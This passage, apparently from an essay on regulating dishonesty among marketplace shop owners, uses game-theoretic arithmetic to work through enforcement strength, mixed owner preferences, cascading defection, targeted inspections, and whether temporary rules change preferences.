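An average penalty above 3 produces restraint under either preference, so a regulator could pass a strict law without doing the study. When lying seriously harms shoppers and the regulator can detect it cheaply, delaying the law to learn more about the owners would be a mistake.

But enforcement can be much weaker than the regulator planned. Suppose the regulator sets a fine of 16, expecting to catch 20% of liars, but catches only 10%. The average penalty is then 1.6 instead of 3.2. Owners with assurance preferences will still hold back from lying if they think their rivals are more than 28% likely to hold back too, while owners with dilemma preferences will all lie. A regulator who skipped the study won't know whether an imperfectly enforced law will work.

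Owners with dilemma preferences also have more reason to look for a substitute that the law doesn't mention, such as invented customer reviews. An owner with assurance preferences who believes her rivals are selling honestly gains nothing by looking for one. The study can therefore help the regulator decide how often to revise the law, even if it doesn't affect the decision to pass it.

### A minority that wants the advantage

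Most markets will probably contain owners of both kinds. With the straight-line assurance values, an owner with assurance preferences stays honest if at least six of her nine rivals do. If three of the ten owners have dilemma preferences, each of the other seven has six honest rivals, so those seven can stay honest. If four do, each of the remaining six has at most five honest rivals, and all ten end up lying. If each owner has a 20% chance of having dilemma preferences, about 12% of ten-shop markets will have four or more such owners.

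With Sen's stricter values, an owner holds back from lying only if everyone else does. One owner with a dilemma preference is then enough to make all ten lie, and 89% of these markets would contain at least one such owner.

Differences in owners' cut-offs can have the same effect. Suppose one owner will never hold back from lying, two will hold back only if all nine rivals do, two require at least seven, and five require at least six. All ten start out honest. When the first owner begins to lie, the two who require nine do too. The remaining seven owners now have only six honest rivals each, so the two who require seven also start lying. That leaves five owners with four honest rivals each, so they start lying as well. A survey would have correctly shown that nine of the ten would hold back if everyone else did, but a voluntary pact would still have failed.

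The marketplace could prevent this by deterring only the first owner. It should apply the same rule to everyone, but it can focus inspections on shops that shoppers or rivals complain about. The nine willing owners have reason to report a liar, since their restraint is worth more when others hold back. In a mixed market like this, a few targeted penalties can do more than a large publicity campaign, and they cost less than treating every owner as a likely cheat.

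### Rules that change what owners want

Even an accurate study describes only what owners wanted before the rule. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use their own diet to illustrate two ways behaviour can change. They ate more pasta after moving to Italy. If they kept eating it after returning home, their tastes would have changed. Otherwise, they would only have been responding to their surroundings. Parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the fine ended. This could reflect a lasting change in what they wanted, but it could equally come from what they had learned about the consequences.

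For the shops, this affects whether a temporary ban can work. A year of honest selling might lead owners to regard honesty as normal, but if they spend that year paying small fines, they might come to see lying as something they can pay for. To find out, the marketplace can repeat the conditional questions some months into the ban, then end enforcement in a few randomly chosen product categories. If sellers there start lying again while they can see that their rivals are still honest, the marketplace should keep enforcing the ban elsewhere.
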